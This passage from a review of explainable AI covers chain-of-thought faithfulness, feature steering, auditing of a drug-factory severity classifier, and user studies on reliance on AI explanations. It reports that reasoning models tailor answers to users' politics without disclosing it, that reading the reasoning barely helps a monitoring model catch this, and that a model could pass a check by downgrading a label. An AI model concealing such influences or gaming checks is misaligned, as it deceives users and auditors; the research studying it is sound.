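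The severity model gets its evidence from company databases instead of a user's message, which may make its reasoning less informative. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this with 15 open-weight models. In one scenario, a county board votes on resettling refugees, and the model can find out whether the user is liberal or conservative. This information is in the user's message or comes from a software tool, either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails. Among answers that followed the user's preference, Gema and colleagues counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, the rate was 8 to 77 percentage points lower when the information came from a tool. It was also lower when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

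Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference in disclosure between information from a tool and information in the user's message for seven models, and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the models disclosed less about information in the user's message.

Gema and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to pick out the tailored answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.71 to 0.73 when it could read everything. Access to the reasoning raised its score by at most 0.02, and made no detectable difference when the preference came from a tool. Severity judgements are a different task from political questions, but this result suggests that an auditor may struggle to find hidden influences by reading the reasoning.

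A good record of correct answers doesn't settle the matter either. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured whether each step in a chain of thought depends on the steps that appear to support it. For a step Aᵢ, let σ(Aᵢ) be the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to derive it from the question q. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. The model's dependence on earlier steps then has two parts:

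- I(Aᵢ; σ(Aᵢ) | q), which the visible argument accounts for
- I(Aᵢ; all other earlier steps | q, σ(Aᵢ)), which it does not

The unfaithfulness score adds up both parts over every step and the final answer, then divides the unexplained part by the total. When the final answer depended more on steps that did not support it, the model tended to be less certain. But unfaithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was correct. Because every term takes the question as given, the score does not count reliance on a hint inside the question as unfaithful.

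### Activity inside the network

Some influences on a decision may never appear in a model's written reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review of Anthropic's published assessment of that model, lists this as one of its main concerns about monitoring the chain of thought. Researchers can look for such influences inside the network.

One common tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers name a feature after the texts that activate it, for example "toxic substance". If that feature was active when the model answered "critical", the model probably represented the contaminant as toxic. To test whether the answer depended on this, researchers can raise or lower the feature's activation, which they call steering, and see whether the answer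 changes.

Attribution scores are a faster alternative to steering every feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP, a widely used attribution method, with steering for 116 features. SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the strength of the features' effects under steering. The paper calls this moderate, but an auditor relying on SHAP would rank many features wrongly. The correlation with the direction of the effects was about zero, so SHAP scores could not be used to tell whether a feature pushed the answer towards "critical" or away from it. The weights of a simple linear probe predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

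A feature's name can also be wrong, as a concept's name is in a reasoning shortcut. And these methods require access to the network's internal activity, which companies that rent a model usually don't have.

### Three questions about a critical deviation

The severity judgement is one step in the formal process that Rombach and colleagues describe, and a "critical" label must trigger a notice to the regulator. An auditor reviewing the case later will ask why this step happened at this point, what evidence the judgement rested on, and whether the system met the formal constraints.

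For the contaminated delivery, the answers might look like this:

- **Why this step?** The inspector recorded the contaminant at 9:14, and the process model requires classification next.
- **On what evidence?** The model received the inspection report, section 7 of the procedure and four past cases. It probably relied most on the contaminant finding. With the full file it answered "critical" in ten runs out of ten, and without that finding in two out of ten.
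- **Were the constraints met?** The answer was one of the three permitted labels. It was "critical", and the system sent the notice at 9:16.

The answers about timing and constraints come from the process engine's records, which are as reliable as the software and the rules people wrote for it. The answer about evidence combines a record with an estimate. The software's records can prove which documents the model received, but which ones it used must be inferred from reruns. Those reruns can mislead, because a report without its main finding is an unfamiliar input for the model. Rombach and colleagues want audit reports to distinguish explicitly between what was recorded and what was estimated.

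In *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that symbolic representations turn the black box into a "glass box", in which auditors can reconstruct exactly which rules or inferences contributed to a decision. They also criticise LIME and SHAP for only approximating what a model does. In the drug factory, the glass box covers the order of the steps and the notice, but the auditor still has only the approximations they criticise to explain why the contamination was judged critical.

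The check on the notice also detects only one kind of error. The software catches the case where the model answers "critical" and no notice follows. But if the model answers "major" when the problem is really critical, no notice is due, so every check passes and the audit record shows no errors. Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme guarantees the structure of the process but not individual judgements.

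Retries can create a further gap. When an answer breaks a constraint, the software prompts the model again and names the constraint. If the model answered "critical" but left out the notice, it could fix the violation by adding the notice or by changing its answer to "major". Either revision would pass the check, so the audit record should include the rejected attempt.

### How errors combine

An explanation can be inaccurate even when every step is recorded accurately. If the model classifies 95% of cases correctly, and the sentence explaining the classification to the manager is accurate in 90%, then 1,000 cases would produce 50 wrong classifications and 100 wrong explanations.

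If the wrong classifications all fall among the cases with wrong explanations, 100 cases have some error and 900 have none. If the two kinds of error never coincide, 150 cases have an error and 850 have none. The share with both parts right is therefore between 85% and 90%, and it would be 85.5% if the errors were independent. In general, for error rates e₁ and e₂ that add up to no more than 1,

1 − (e₁ + e₂) ≤ share with both right ≤ 1 − max(e₁, e₂).

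The symbolic trace does not appear in this formula. A perfect trace adds no errors, but it can't remove any of the others.

The manager may be better off with the lower total. With 900 fully correct cases, every wrong classification comes with a wrong explanation, which gives her little help in finding the error. With 850, she gets an accurate explanation of the basis for every wrong classification, so she might read that the model relied on a past case about a different substance and overrule the classification.

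Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. If only 20 of the 1,000 cases are actually critical, a model that is right 95% of the time could misclassify all 20.

Rombach and colleagues therefore want the software to send uncertain cases to a person. One method they discuss, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that includes the correct one in, say, 95% of cases. If the set contains only "critical", the process continues. If it contains "major" and "critical", a person decides. The 95% is an average and depends on new cases resembling the ones used for calibration, so the method may fail on a kind of contamination that the factory has never seen.

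### One agent that receives everything

Answering the question about evidence requires a record of that evidence. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) propose sending all of a robot's information through a Central Executive. It contains a belief-desire-intention agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an Explainer, which stores the raw sensor data, the beliefs the agent formed from that data and the plans those beliefs triggered. Machine learning is limited to narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images.

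Their example is a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation. While travelling from waypoint A to waypoint B, it diverts to waypoint C. If the operator asks why, the Explainer can answer that the sensors indicated an obstacle and that the rover must not collide with obstacles. It can also show her the image. This is more helpful than the pancake robot's explanation, which could report only its belief that there was no mixer. If the obstacle is actually a shadow, the operator can see that, although she still won't know why the classifier got it wrong. The method helps less with data that people can't judge by looking, such as a plausible series of readings from a faulty radiation sensor.

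The Explainer can also answer questions about things the rover has not done. If a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to waypoint X, the agent tries out the instruction without moving and finds that X is too close to a storage drum. This lets the inspector test whether the agent follows its safety rules. But the agent measures the distance on its map, so if a worker has moved a drum and nobody has updated the map, the agent could approve an unsafe waypoint.

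Formal verification of this agent, like the safety proof for the ambulance, covers only what the agent believes and decides. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a program that can prove the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal.

They claim that routing everything through one place ensures that the Explainer has the information it needs. This is true of what the components send and receive, but not of the calculation inside a neural network, which stays within the network. They had not yet built the system when they wrote the paper, so they had not tested whether a real robot can store and search so much data.

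### Checking the argument instead of the network

In *The Argument is the Explanation*, Cakar and Kristensson (2026) propose judging AI agents by the arguments they give for their conclusions, without inspecting the neural network. They point out that people already judge colleagues this way, since nobody can observe the neural processes behind a colleague's conclusion.

In one system, several language-model agents write a risk assessment together. Another language model extracts the claims, and a smaller network labels each ordered pair of claims as support, attack or unrelated. A solver searches for large sets of claims that do not attack one another and that counter every attack from claims outside the set. Users can also add facts. For example, if the assessment includes the claim that a contaminant is harmless at the measured concentration, and a user adds that this concentration is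 twice the safe limit, the program should report that the added fact attacks the claim.

This avoids looking inside the agents' networks, but it relies on two more networks to read what the agents wrote. The one that labels pairs had an F1 score of 0.79 on a collection of about 290 short argumentative texts, and a far larger model reached only 0.81. The smaller network found 70% of the attacks, and each attack it misses may result in a false claim being accepted.

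It also labelled 19% of unrelated pairs as related. A set of 100 claims forms 9,900 ordered pairs. If 9,500 of these are unrelated and the error rate stays the same, the graph will contain about 1,800 false links. Comparing only claims from nearby sections reduces the number of false links but could miss a contradiction between page 2 and page 40.

Cakar and Kristensson tested the fact-checking by choosing statements from a risk assessment and planting facts that contradicted them. The program found the contradictions, which shows that the method can work, but the test did not measure how often it would miss an error that nobody had planted. A person also has to supply the facts, so the program can catch only mistakes about things someone thought to write down.

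A sound argument may also not be the reason for the decision, just as an employer can give a good reason for dismissing someone and have a different motive. If the manager wants to know whether "critical" is justified, she needs a sound argument and may not care how the model arrived at its answer. But an auditor might suspect that the model treats problems from one supplier more leniently. Since the model can write a reasonable argument for "major" every time, the auditor would learn more by changing the supplier's name in the file and running the classification again.

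### What each kind of agent can explain

The other hybrid designs have the same division. The label "guaranteed" in the table applies only if the symbolic software works as specified and the explanation accurately reports the software's trace. Marra and colleagues add that a formal guarantee covers what the user wanted only if the specification captures it.

| Kind of agent | Guaranteed | Estimated | Not shown |
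|---|---|---|---|
| Network that passes concepts to rules | Which rules applied to which concepts, and the verdict that follows | How likely each concept is to be right, and which parts of the input influenced it | Why the network produced the concept, and whether the concept means what its name says |
| Network trained with rules but run without them | Nothing about the individual decision | Which parts of the input influenced the output | Any reasoning from the rules |
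| Belief-desire-intention agent with learned perception | Which beliefs, goals and preferences led to the action | How likely the beliefs are to be true | Why perception produced a belief, and the reason for a preference unless a designer recorded it |
| Language model with a solver or planner | That the verdict follows from the formulas, or that the plan reaches the goal in the formal description | Whether the formulas match the original text, and whether free wording matches the result | Why the model chose this translation |
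| Process model with a language model | The order of steps, the form of the answer and the required follow-up | Which evidence influenced the judgement, and how likely it is to be right | The computation behind the judgement |
| Learned policy with a shield | Which actions the shield blocked, and the risk values and threshold it used | The real risk, which depends on perception and on the model of the environment | Why the policy preferred its action |

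## Whether explanations help people rely on AI correctly

A loan officer can read an accurate explanation of an AI's decision and still approve the decision when it is wrong. Only experiments can show whether explanations change which decisions people accept, and most of these experiments have tested systems that use only machine learning, such as a classifier or a language model working alone, rather than hybrid agents.

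### Measuring reliance

Take the bank's agent again, with 80 of its 100 verdicts right, and suppose the officer sees no explanations. Her decisions fall into four groups:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| She confirms it | 56 | 10 |
| She overturns it | 24 | 10 |

She accepts 56 of the 80 right verdicts (70%) and 10 of the 20 wrong ones (50%). The 50% rate measures her overreliance. The gap between the two rates, 20 percentage points, measures how well she tells right verdicts from wrong ones. It would be 100 points if she never made a mistake and about zero if she accepted verdicts at random, however many she accepted.

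The bank then adds explanations. On a questionnaire, the officer's trust in the agent rises from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. She now confirms 68 right verdicts (85%) and 13 wrong ones (65%). The gap is still 20 points, so she trusts the agent more but is no better at telling when it is wrong.

Her accuracy has improved all the same, from 66 correct decisions to 75. Let p be the share of verdicts that are right, a the acceptance rate for right verdicts and b the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Then

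accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

If explanations raise acceptance of the agent's correct and incorrect recommendations by the same amount d, accuracy changes by (2p − 1)d, where p is the share of recommendations that are correct. Here that is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points, which the officer gained simply by agreeing more often with an agent that is usually right. If the agent were right half the time, the same change would have gained her nothing. An experiment that reports only accuracy can therefore make an explanation look informative when it just led people to agree more often.

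*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses another measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The officer's false trust is about 15% without explanations (10 of 66) and about 16% with them (13 of 81). False trust depends heavily on how reliable the system is. If the agent were right 95% of the time and the officer kept her original acceptance rates, her false trust would be less than 4%, even though she would still accept half of the wrong verdicts.

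None of these measures can tell whether the advice influenced her. If she had already decided to refuse a loan, she would confirm a refusal without relying on the agent at all. Many researchers therefore ask people to decide first, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice and found that 20 used this procedure. It allows two further measures:

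- **Relative AI reliance** covers the cases where the person is wrong at first and the advice is right. It is the share in which she switches to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers the cases where she is right at first and the advice is wrong. It is the share in which she keeps her answer.

If the officer's first answer is right in ten cases where the agent is wrong, and she keeps it in six of them, her relative self-reliance is 60%. Deciding before seeing the agent's advice may make people think harder than they otherwise would. In ordinary use the advice usually comes first, so these experiments may understate overreliance.

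A questionnaire can't replace these measures. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with her.

### Trust and accuracy across many studies

Explanations seem to go with slightly higher trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Squared, this means explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. Elsewhere they give the correlation as 0.194, and they call it "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others. It is weak by the scale they cite, which puts moderate correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

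The results also varied a lot. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average may be a poor guide to any particular system. They describe a case from Vienna, where Cech and Wagner worked with residents on a tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the explanations of how the tool calculated its figures, but they trusted it largely because they believed researchers rather than a company had made it.

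Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys or questionnaires, so this analysis cannot show whether participants' trust was justified. People's decisions are more useful evidence of this. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between predefined options that were either right or wrong. Haag reports standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups' average accuracy by the typical spread between individuals.

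Most of the benefit of AI advice with explanations seems to come from the advice. People who received both did better than people who received no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but they did better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If individuals' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the first difference is about five points and the second about one.

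Even the overall effect of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment for flaws that could bias its result, such as failing to describe how people were assigned to groups or leaving many participants out of the analysis. The 17 experiments with a low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.05, which is not statistically significant. The average was 0.11 for experiments with some concerns and 0.28 for the four with a high risk. Without those four, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its confidence interval includes zero.

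The kind of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for explanations that show how much each input feature mattered, 0.07 for examples of similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe what would have to change for the result to change. Chance could easily produce these differences, so they are not a good reason to choose one format over another.

An average effect close to zero can occur when some explanations help and others do harm. Haag discusses a study by Herm in which people doing a medical image task performed better and reported less mental effort when the explanation answered "why?" than when it described the model's general logic or hypothetical changes. In an investment task studied by Bauer and colleagues, feature explanations changed how people weighed information, and some people made worse decisions as a result. Haag suggests that the effect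 depends on whether the explanation's format suits the task. This is plausible, but the combined data did not allow a direct test.

Haag's analysis also measures only accuracy. A small gain in accuracy could come from people accepting more advice, whether correct or incorrect, as the officer's case shows.

### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can give reasons in fluent prose, which readers may find easier to use than a chart of feature weights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations improve decisions. Their 320 participants predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Each participant saw a table of facts about the student or person, such as age and education, and a prediction by OpenAI's language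 model GPT-4o. The model was right about 67 to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the prompt.

A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word, and participants could answer only when it was complete. Each participant made 20 predictions and learned after each one whether it was right.

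Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. The four groups differed significantly in reliance (p = 0.03) but not in accuracy (p = 0.44), and the neutral explanations increased reliance most clearly. The extremely persuasive ones increased it less, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

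Accuracy stayed the same, although relying more on a model that is usually right should improve it. Marusich and colleagues looked into this after seeing the data and found that much of the increase in reliance was on wrong predictions. The gain from accepting more right predictions and the loss from accepting more wrong ones can cancel out. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and explanations raise acceptance of its right predictions by three percentage points and of its wrong ones by seven. Accuracy then gains 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and loses 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points.

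This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be tested in a new study. The null result for accuracy can rule out a large benefit from these narratives but not a small one, because an experiment with 80 participants per style would usually miss an effect as small as Haag's average of 0.09.

The task may have limited how much an explanation could help. Nobody can tell from a student's age, absences and parents' education whether she passed a course. The model based its explanation on facts that participants could already see in the table, so the text offered an interpretation of those facts but no new information to check.

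### Five ways of presenting an answer

Palod and colleagues chose problems whose answers are definitely right or wrong, but hard to check. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry, and came from a very competitive entrance exam for Indian engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, recruited online, who knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem.

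Each participant saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. Palod and colleagues chose the problems so that four answers were right and four were wrong. Four problems were the same for everyone, and the program drew the other four at random. For each problem, participants said whether they knew how to solve it, saw the model's answer and judged whether it was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

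There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw one of the following:

- the model's full reasoning trace
- a summary of the trace, similar to what many commercial chatbots show
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was correct
- a two-sided explanation, with arguments for and against the answer

The results were as follows. The gap is the difference between the first two columns.

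| Participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% | 60.4% |

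Random guessing would produce a gap of zero and the right answer half the time, so people who saw only the answer did barely better than chance.

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers. The resulting gap was as large as the one for two-sided explanations, and the people shown each were equally accurate. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided explanations improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

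They also write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. By their own definition, false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They acknowledge this in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. If "false trust" is taken to mean accepting wrong answers, only the one-sided explanations increased it, by about four points. (Another of their tables gives slightly different figures, which imply that traces increased it by about two points.)

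With two-sided explanations, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones. Summaries had both effects too, though smaller ones, contrary to a further claim that only two-sided explanations did.

The paper reports no significance tests or confidence intervals to support the word "significantly". Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgements. If these were independent, the difference between two rates would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points. Acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54.2% to 46.9% with two-sided explanations and rose from 54.2% to 58.0% with one-sided explanations, but both changes are well within that margin. The increases in acceptance of right answers with traces and with one-sided explanations are just outside it. But each person made several judgements, which probably widens the true margin, so even these increases are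 weak evidence.

The experiment is therefore too small to rank the formats. Out of 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people given two-sided explanations accepted about seven fewer of each than people given traces. This suggests that two-sided explanations are worth a larger trial, especially where accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm.

Whether that is a good exchange depends on how reliable the system is. If a model is right 90% of the time and people's acceptance rates stay the same, then out of 1,000 answers, readers of two-sided explanations would reject about seven more of the 100 wrong answers than readers of traces, but also about 66 more of the 900 right ones. This might be worthwhile when checking for dangerous drug interactions, but would probably be a nuisance for homework.

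The usefulness of two-sided explanations also depends on the quality of the objections. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the model solved an integral correctly. The arguments against its answer list mistakes that somebody might make, such as getting a sign wrong, but none that the model made. A careful reader could recognise these objections as empty, but a model can produce similar ones for any answer, and a reader who can't judge them learns only that the answer might be wrong.

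Results also varied with how well people thought they knew the problem. Among those who said they might solve it with more time, accuracy was highest with two-sided explanations (64.0%), compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. Among those who said they could not solve it, accuracy was slightly higher with traces (58.9%) than with two-sided explanations (56.7%). People who said they knew the answer immediately were most accurate with no explanation (80.0%) and least accurate with two-sided explanations (61.5%). Some of them may have abandoned a right answer after reading the arguments against it. However, few people knew the answers to such hard problems, so this comparison probably rests on a small number of judgements.

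### Taking an explanation as a sign of competence

*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) became a standard reference for the view that explanations can increase overreliance on AI. According to Palod and colleagues, explanations in the study made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

One possible reason is that people treat the existence of an explanation as evidence that the system knows what it is doing. This is reasonable with many human experts, because somebody who doesn't understand a problem usually finds it hard to explain an answer. But a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, so the same habit misleads people.

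Palod and colleagues give this explanation for the effect of reasoning traces, which resemble the way a person works through a problem. Some of their data fit it. After each judgement, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Those who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, although only half the answers were right. Those who did not find it helpful accepted 35.6% of answers and were more accurate, at 66.7% compared with 55.8%.

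These figures don't show whether people's opinions of the explanation influenced their judgment of the answer or the other way around. Participants gave their opinion of the explanation after judging the answer, so those who rejected an answer may have been reluctant to call its explanation helpful. Some wrong answers may also have come with visibly muddled traces, which would give readers good reason to find the traces unhelpful and reject the answer.

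An explanation that people find helpful may be plausible but not faithful to the model's reasoning. Participants rated one-sided explanations helpful 83.0% of the time and traces 56.5% of the time, although a different model wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers.

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues partly supports this account. Neutral explanations increased reliance, and stronger rhetoric did not increase it further. This is roughly what one would expect if readers respond to the presence of a sensible-looking reason without examining how strong it is. But the persuasive versions also contained exaggerated claims, which may have put some readers off, so the comparison does not isolate the effect.

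### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than it seems worth. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, with experiments in which people and a simulated AI looked for the way out of a maze. Raees and Papangelis give the everyday example that people are less likely to accept bad advice about an email to their boss, where a mistake could embarrass them, than about whether a tweet sounds positive or negative.

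In the loan officer's case, let q be her estimate of the probability that a verdict is wrong, s the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from confirming a wrong verdict, and c the cost of checking. A check is worth her while if

q × s × L > c.

Suppose she thinks one verdict in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and a wrong verdict costs the bank €500. A check then saves the bank €40 on average. If she has to find the payslips in another system and compare them with the bank statement, checking takes €50 of her time, so it makes sense to skip it. It becomes worthwhile if the explanation puts the relevant payslip next to the verdict and checking takes only €10 of her time.

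The same explanation can also lower q. If it sounds so competent that she thinks only one verdict in 50 is wrong, a check seems worth just €8, and she will skip it even at the lower cost. An explanation can therefore make checking easier and still lead people to check less often. This might be one reason experiments disagree so much.

Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*) argue from the disappointing results that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. A list of feature weights for a prediction about a student's grade does not do this, since a person can agree that absences matter and still not know whether this student passed. But anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it hits a wall.

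Experiments may exaggerate the problem by giving participants little reason to check. Marusich and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for a correct judgement, a small reward for working through an integral. Someone deciding about her own medical treatment has far more at stake, but a loan officer with a long queue may have as little incentive to check as a paid participant.

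### Making people think first

If people do not engage with the decision, a designer can make them do so. *To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as requiring a person to decide before seeing the AI's advice. These reduced overreliance compared with simply showing an explanation. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which gives a company that judges its product by customer satisfaction a reason to avoid them.

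Later results are broadly similar, though there aren't many. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, cognitive forcing and second opinions helped people rely on AI more appropriately, while explanations based on features or similar examples had no effect. Each of these conclusions is based on one to three studies. Twenty of the review's 22 studies used people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI, so it isn't clear how far the results apply to professionals using real systems.

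Marusich and colleagues tried to make people read explanations by revealing the text gradually and withholding the answer buttons until the end, but accuracy did not improve. People can read a whole explanation and still adopt its conclusion without thinking about the case themselves. If they have to commit to their own answer first, they can compare it with the AI's advice and look more closely where the two differ.

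Asking the loan officer to decide before seeing the agent's verdict works only if she can form a reasonable opinion of her own. She can look at three payslips and decide whether they seem genuine. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, most participants could not have solved the problems, so asking them to decide first would have produced mostly guesses. Deciding first also takes time, and if an agent is right 99% of the time, requiring an independent decision on every case removes much of the agent's benefit. A bank might want to require one only for large loans or uncertain verdicts.

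### Showing uncertainty

Singling out the uncertain verdicts requires some indication of how likely each one is to be wrong. Confidence scores could provide this, but the evidence for them is mixed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020, cited by Palod and colleagues) found that showing confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. People could not tell right answers from wrong ones when the confidence scores were similar.

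For example, suppose the agent gives 100 verdicts a confidence of 70%, and 30 of them turn out to be wrong. The score is perfectly calibrated and gives the officer reason to be careful with all 100, but she can't tell from it which 30 to overturn. If she has no other information, her best policy is still to confirm every one. The score becomes useful when she can check verdicts in some other way, because it helps her choose which ones to check.

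Marusich and colleagues report a more favourable result from their earlier work, in which people made better decisions with information about uncertainty than with the prediction alone. The one study of this kind in the review by Raees and Papangelis found no effect on appropriate reliance. The difference may depend on whether people have information that the model lacks. If they do, they can take a low confidence score as a sign to use that information.

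### Giving people the evidence

A system can show the sources behind an answer instead of explaining it. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Inconsistencies within an explanation did too, presumably because they alerted readers to a problem.

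Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that participants in this kind of task opened a source only 22 to 28% of the time. They suggest that much of the benefit of the links came from the credibility of the sources, which the researchers had vetted, and not from reading them. Outside an experiment, nobody may have vetted the sources, and a link that few people open could make an answer seem credible even when the source does not support it.

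Warren and colleagues therefore made the evidence easy to access. Their 208 participants each assessed eight claims of the kind that fact-checkers investigate. For each claim, a language model predicted whether it was true and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open the two documents the model had used without leaving the page. One group received no further explanation, a second read why the model had reached its verdict, and a third read why it was more or less certain, for instance because the two documents conflicted. The claims varied in whether the model was right and in whether its certainty was high or low.

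Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, regardless of whether the model was right, whether its certainty was high, or whether they also had an explanation. Participants who had an explanation used the documents less, but returned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. The more participants trusted the system, the more they tended to use its explanations rather than the documents.

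This is a reason for the bank to be cautious about adding a well-written summary to a set of payslips. The officers who trust the agent most are the most likely to stop at the summary, and they also most need to look at the payslips when the agent is wrong. However, the link between trust and the use of explanations is only a correlation. People may have trusted the system because its explanations seemed good, or used the explanations because they already trusted it.

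A small pilot before the main experiment also suggests that people's use of explanations depends heavily on how much time they have. Warren and colleagues first asked people to decide whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit. After three sessions, they noticed that participants often read the documents and ignored the model's verdict and explanation, because the documents were enough to answer the question. To make people engage with the model, they limited each claim to five minutes and instead asked participants to choose between using the model's prediction and doing more research.

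## User trials with symbolic and hybrid agents

Researchers were already testing symbolic explanations on users in the 1990s. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (1995), Ye and Johnson gave 20 auditors a simulated expert system with three kinds of explanation: the chain of rules behind a conclusion, the reasons that justified it, and the system's overall strategy. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice, and justifications had the largest effect. This fits Clancey's experience with MYCIN, whose rule traces left out the medical reasons. But measuring acceptance alone doesn't show whether people would also accept bad advice.

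### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* reports a trial with two agents that act on goals and beliefs. Winikoff recruited adults online and received 161 responses. He removed 30 people who failed an attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. This left 104 people, about 35 in each of three groups.

Participants read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Each scenario described the situation and what the agent did. One group then read a full explanation and another read a contrastive one, which keeps only the factors that separate the action from an alternative. The third group got no explanation. After each scenario, participants said whether the agent had done what it should, and after each set of three they filled in a trust questionnaire with a scale from 1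 to 5. The median scores were:

| | No explanation | Full explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.5 |
| Rescue drone | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 | 3.67 |

The paper reports the medians for full explanations in two places, with the robot's and drone's values swapped, but both are close to 3. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both the robot (p = 0.009) and the drone (p = 0.042). Trust did not differ significantly between either kind of explanation and no explanation.

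In two of the six scenarios, the group with full explanations was also significantly less confident that the agent had acted correctly than the group with none. In one, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula (p = 0.010), and in the other, the drone flies to a charging station (p = 0.012). A strict correction for testing six scenarios would require p < 0.05/6, or about 0.008. Neither result meets that threshold, so both need repeating.

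At the end, all participants compared the two kinds of explanation side by side. They preferred the contrastive one in the first two pancake scenarios and the full one in the spatula and charging scenarios, with no clear preference in the other two. People therefore preferred full explanations in the same two scenarios where reading one had lowered confidence. These results may be compatible, because someone who sees both explanations can tell that the contrastive one leaves out something important, such as the drone's low battery, while someone who sees only the full one may find it long-winded. Winikoff suspects that length or complexity reduced trust.

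Another possible reason is that the explanations contained little that participants didn't already know. In one scenario, participants were told that there was no mixer, and the robot then repeated this in its explanation. Winikoff cites a related result by Kaptein and colleagues (2019), who tested a health-support application for children with type 1 diabetes. Users who received explanations were less likely to follow the application's recommendations, and the researchers speculated that being told things they already knew had put users off.

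The drone's full explanations also seem to contain a mistake. In two of its three scenarios, the drone is delivering supplies, but the full explanation printed in the paper says its task is to guide the first responder. The contrastive versions don't mention the task. If participants noticed the mismatch, they had a good reason to trust the drone less that was unrelated to the explanation's length.

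### Trust in an agent that is never wrong

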